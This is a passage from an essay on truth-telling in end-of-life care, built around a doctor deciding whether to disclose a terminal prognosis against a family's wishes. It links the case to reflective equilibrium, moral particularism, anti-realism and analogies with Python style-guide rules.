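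### The family's custom and the patient's wish

According to Manalo and colleagues, many Filipino families believe that full disclosure harms patients, and they often ask doctors to withhold bad news. Such a custom partly serves to coordinate relatives and staff, who need to know who hears the news first and who speaks for the patient. Otherwise, Dr Lin may discuss hospices with Teresa while Marco tells her that she will recover. A family can manage well under more than one arrangement, just as a software team can indent its code with either tabs or spaces.

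But the custom is poor evidence of what Teresa herself wants. In the same Philippine study, 112 of the 161 patients who answered wanted to know, at least in general terms, how long they were likely to live. *What Is a Good Death in South Asia?* describes Indian and Pakistani patients who thought it was important to know their prognosis, although nearly a quarter of the dialysis patients in one Pakistani study didn't place great emphasis on knowing. Some clinicians discussed in *Is It Worth Knowing That You Might Die Tomorrow?* think respecting patients' decisions includes respecting a right not to know.

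Dr Lin can find out by asking Teresa. *Staging prognostic discussions about glioblastoma*, a paper on a brain cancer, advises doctors to tell relatives that they respect the family's values but will not lie to the patient. The doctor can then ask the patient whether she wants to hear the news herself or have her family hear it. If Teresa says, "Talk to my son," Marco gets what he asked for and the nurse has no reason to object. The dispute would end without anyone having to decide whether comfort matters more than knowledge.

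### What remains after the weighing

Suppose instead that Teresa wants to know everything, and that Marco is right when he says she always wants that and then doesn't sleep for weeks. No study can show whether being able to choose between more chemotherapy and going home to see her sister is worth those sleepless nights.

Dr Lin can still argue that Teresa seems the right person to weigh the distress against the lost time, since both would be hers. If Dr Lin waits until Teresa is too ill to travel, she will no longer be able to choose whether to go. Marco can reply that Dr Lin could still tell his mother next week, but that telling her can't be undone. They both want Teresa's last months to go well by her own standards, so facts about Teresa still matter to the argument. If she has always regretted decisions that other people made for her, that is a strong reason to tell her now.

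The nurse may object to arguing this way at all. Suppose everyone agreed that Teresa would be happier not knowing and would make the same choices either way, and Teresa then asked Dr Lin, "Am I dying?" The nurse thinks a false answer would still wrong Teresa. She might mean that Teresa would still have a claim to the truth even if something outweighed it. If Dr Lin lied to get Teresa through a dangerous night, Dr Lin would still owe her an explanation in the morning. Or the nurse might mean that no amount of comfort could outweigh the claim. Someone who judges acts only by their outcomes would say that honesty is just one more thing to weigh. Evidence about patients can't settle this disagreement, because the two sides may agree about every effect.

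Coding disputes have nothing quite like this claim. If Omar's team splits up a function it should have kept whole, the team has chosen badly but hasn't wronged the function. The claim also belongs to Teresa. She can give it up by asking Dr Lin to speak to Marco, but Marco can't give it up for her, and a custom doesn't remove it. Whether the claim gives a reason to a doctor who doesn't care about honesty depends on whether moral standards are authoritative.

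Dr Lin tells Marco that she won't lie to his mother, and asks Teresa what she wants to know. Teresa asks whether she will live to see her granddaughter's wedding in the autumn. Dr Lin says she doesn't expect so, and promises to keep looking after her.

### Adjusting principles and judgements

Dr Lin will face similar requests again, so she tries out the principle that doctors should tell patients whatever they ask about their own illness. Then she thinks of a man who asked during a panic attack, and whom she waited an hour to answer. Waiting still seems right to her, so she changes the principle to allow for that. She also remembers another patient, who asked how long he had to live. She told him not to worry about such things. This seemed kind at the time, but it conflicts with her principle, and she can't find anything about his case that would justify an exception, so she decides she was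 wrong.

Philosophers call the result of this process reflective equilibrium, the state in which a person's principles and judgements about cases fit together. In 1955 Nelson Goodman described how people do this with the rules of logic, giving up rules that lead to conclusions they can't accept and conclusions that break rules they are unwilling to change. John Rawls named the method and applied it to justice in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). He started from considered judgements, which are the ones people make when they are calm, know the facts and have nothing to gain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Reasoning* (2003) notes that we may reject a whole moral theory because its implications for particular cases seem wrong to us on reflection.

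Programmers revise style guides in much the same way. For years, the Python guide told programmers who split a long sum over several lines to end each line with its plus or minus sign. This scattered the signs down a ragged right-hand edge, where readers had to look to see whether the next amount was added or subtracted. In 2016 the guide began to recommend putting the sign at the start of the next line in new code. A researcher could test whether this is an improvement by timing people as they read sums in both layouts, but Dr Lin can check her principle only against other judgements, which may be no more reliable.

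The philosopher Richard Brandt objected that the method merely reshuffles people's prejudices. A slaveholder who adjusted his principles to fit his belief that slavery is acceptable would only make his defence of slavery more consistent. One reply is that his belief isn't a considered judgement, because he profits from it. Another reply, from Norman Daniels, is that people should also test their views against rival moral theories and against what they know about psychology and society. A slaveholder who thinks that all men are equal, or that the people he owns are incapable of learning, would find his position harder to defend under that test.

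These replies work against most real prejudices, which usually depend on false beliefs or on exceptions nobody can explain, but not against someone whose terrible judgements fit together. The philosophers Thomas Kelly and Sarah McGrath imagine a calm, well-informed person who is convinced that people ought occasionally to kill at random. He could reach a perfect equilibrium, and critics could fault it only by relying on their own moral judgement.

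### How much of good judgement fits into rules

The Python guide tells programmers to ignore a recommendation that would make their code harder to read. This advice appears under the heading "A Foolish Consistency is the Hobgoblin of Little Minds", which is borrowed from Ralph Waldo Emerson.

A program called pycodestyle checks code against many of the guide's rules. For example, it can flag every line longer than 79 characters. Some lines need to be longer, such as a comment consisting of a web address that won't work if split. The people who wrote the checker anticipated this and made an exception. For cases they didn't anticipate, a programmer can add a note that makes the checker skip the line, but the checker can't check whether the programmer had a good reason.

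Dr Lin might also manage with a rule and a long list of exceptions, though John McDowell argued in 1979 that no list would be long enough. He thought that however carefully we wrote down what a good person would do, applying the list mechanically would seem wrong in some cases. McDowell also used Ludwig Wittgenstein's example of a pupil who learns to add 2, gets to 1,000, continues with 1,004 and 1,008, and insists that he is going on in the same way. We can follow even this simple rule only because we share a sense of what counts as going on in the same way. The example shows that people who can't fully state their rule may still be judging consistently. It doesn't show that morality is especially hard to write down, since computers add 2 without difficulty.

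Jonathan Dancy argues more specifically that a fact can be a reason for an act in one case and against it in another. If Marco asks Dr Lin to keep quiet about his mother's surprise party, his request is a reason to say nothing. If he asks Dr Lin to keep Teresa ignorant so that she won't change her will, his request is a reason to tell her. A rule that always gave the same weight to a family's wishes would get one of these cases wrong.

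Shelly Kagan drew a similar lesson from James Rachels's pair of cases. In one, a man drowns his young cousin in the bath for an inheritance. In the other, he finds the boy already drowning and just watches. The two acts seem equally bad, and Rachels concluded that the difference between killing and letting die doesn't matter. Kagan calls this reasoning the "additive fallacy", because a factor that makes no difference in one pair of cases may make a difference in others. Lying to Teresa to get her house might be no worse than keeping silent to get it. But if she hasn't asked about her prognosis, Dr Lin's silence may still be much better than a lie.

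Principles can still be useful on this model. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes whether moral truths depend on principles from whether principles help people think. A loose principle, such as that people should normally help those in dire need, may be a good guide even if it has many exceptions. Comparisons with settled cases also help. Someone unsure about paid surrogate motherhood can ask whether it is more like hiring a babysitter or prostitution. Similarly, the Python guide shows examples of good and bad code beside many of its rules.

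Firm rules are most useful where people's judgement is biased or hard to check. Van der Velden and colleagues report that about half of patients with advanced cancer don't know their prognosis, and that doctors are often reluctant to discuss it. A doctor who dreads the conversation and decides each day whether to have it may keep putting it off. Kant thought that moral reasoning should counter this tendency to make exceptions for ourselves. Doctors may also misjudge what patients want. *Conspiracy of Silence in Head and Neck Cancer Diagnosis* covers one study in which 30% of patients wanted something different from what doctors did when giving the diagnosis.

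A hospital could therefore require doctors to ask every seriously ill patient, early on, how much she wants to know and who else should hear it. Colleagues can check whether Dr Lin asked more easily than whether she had a good reason not to. Asking will occasionally be unkind, since some patients will guess from the question that the news is bad. The rule also leaves a lot to the doctor's judgement, such as how to begin and when to stop talking.

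### Why an anti-realist should bother

If there are moral facts, Dr Lin may get closer to them by making her principles and judgements fit together. If there are none, it is less clear why she should bother. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith asks this about anti-realists in general. Scientists look for a simple curve that fits their data because they expect it to be a better guide to the truth. An anti-realist who looks for simple principles to fit her intuitions seems to have no such truth to find, so she could just do whatever seems right in each case. The obvious objection is that slaveholders could also have defended doing what seemed right to them, but the anti-realist still has to explain what their mistake was.

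Carlsmith considers two common answers to why values should be consistent and finds neither sufficient. One is that some people like their values to be consistent. That would make consistency one preference among many, and a weak one compared with concerns about suffering and death. The other is that people with inconsistent preferences can lose money. Someone who prefers apples to oranges, oranges to pears and pears to apples might pay for a series of trades and end up with the fruit she started with. But such traps are rare, and she can avoid many of them by making a plan and sticking to it. Changing her preferences also has a downside, because she may care about each of them more than about the money.

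His own answer, in a second essay, starts from what a person can do. Dr Lin may tell one colleague that she always answers patients' questions and another that she always follows the family's wishes. When Teresa asks and Marco objects, she can't do both, whether or not she cares about philosophy. Dr Lin may also be wrong about what she does. If she went through her old cases, she might find that she had told the truth to patients who came alone and withheld it from those with forceful relatives. She could then ask whether she wants to be that kind of doctor.

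Carlsmith thinks this last step involves a choice. In his example, a person is horrified to hear about a dog kept in a cramped crate, then remembers that the pork on her plate came from a pig kept in much the same way. She feels nothing for the pig. She wonders whether she only cares about animals with soft fur, but finds that she would mind if a hippo were treated this way. She eventually realizes that she cares about the animals her culture has taught her to care about. A realist may call this a bias, but then has to explain how anyone's feelings could detect moral facts. Carlsmith suggests that she look again at what is happening to the pig and decide what to do. If she stops eating pork because pigs suffer, it will be true that she cares about them, even if she still feels nothing.

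On this account, an anti-realist can correct plans that nobody could carry out, false beliefs about herself, and failures to look closely at what she is doing. Most real wrongdoing probably involves at least one of these. But someone could look as closely as possible at the pig, understand exactly how producing his dinner harms it, and go on eating without any inconsistency. Carlsmith's account doesn't explain what mistake this person has made. Carlsmith admits that anti-realists find it harder to make sense of getting things right, and that looking more closely at something tends to pull him toward realism.

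### Where the method can mislead

People who have learned to look for questions of effect may start to treat moral questions as questions of effect too. The palliative care blog Pallimed did this in *EOL discussions and EOL outcomes* (2008). It cited the apparent benefits of early conversations about dying and argued that they should be standard for patients with advanced cancer, calling this "not a 'moral' question, but a clinical one" of getting the best outcome. But someone still has to decide whether the best outcome for Teresa is the calmest, the longest or the one she would choose.

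The mistake also makes the case for honesty depend too heavily on the latest results. *Elements of End-of-Life Discussions Associated With Patients' Reported Outcomes* began with 200 lung cancer patients and found that none of the topics their doctors had discussed with them was significantly linked to how they felt or what care they received. If benefits of that kind were the only reason to tell Teresa, this study would seriously weaken the case for telling her. The nurse would still think Teresa should get an honest answer. Marco might not change his mind either, even if he learned that the truth would not harm his mother, because he may think a good son carries this burden for her.

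The opposite danger is to treat a serious wrong as a difference of style. Suppose Teresa is dying. She asks every morning whether she is, and everyone tells her that she is getting better. A doctor who says that families here do things differently is treating the lie like a choice between tabs and spaces. Programmers who dislike a house style can argue against it or leave, but Teresa can't argue against an arrangement that nobody has told her about, and she loses her last chance to see her sister because of it.

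Someone can also mistake a difference of style for a wrong. If Teresa has said she wants Marco to hear the news and decide what to pass on, a doctor who insists on telling her everything himself is ignoring her request, not defending her right to know.
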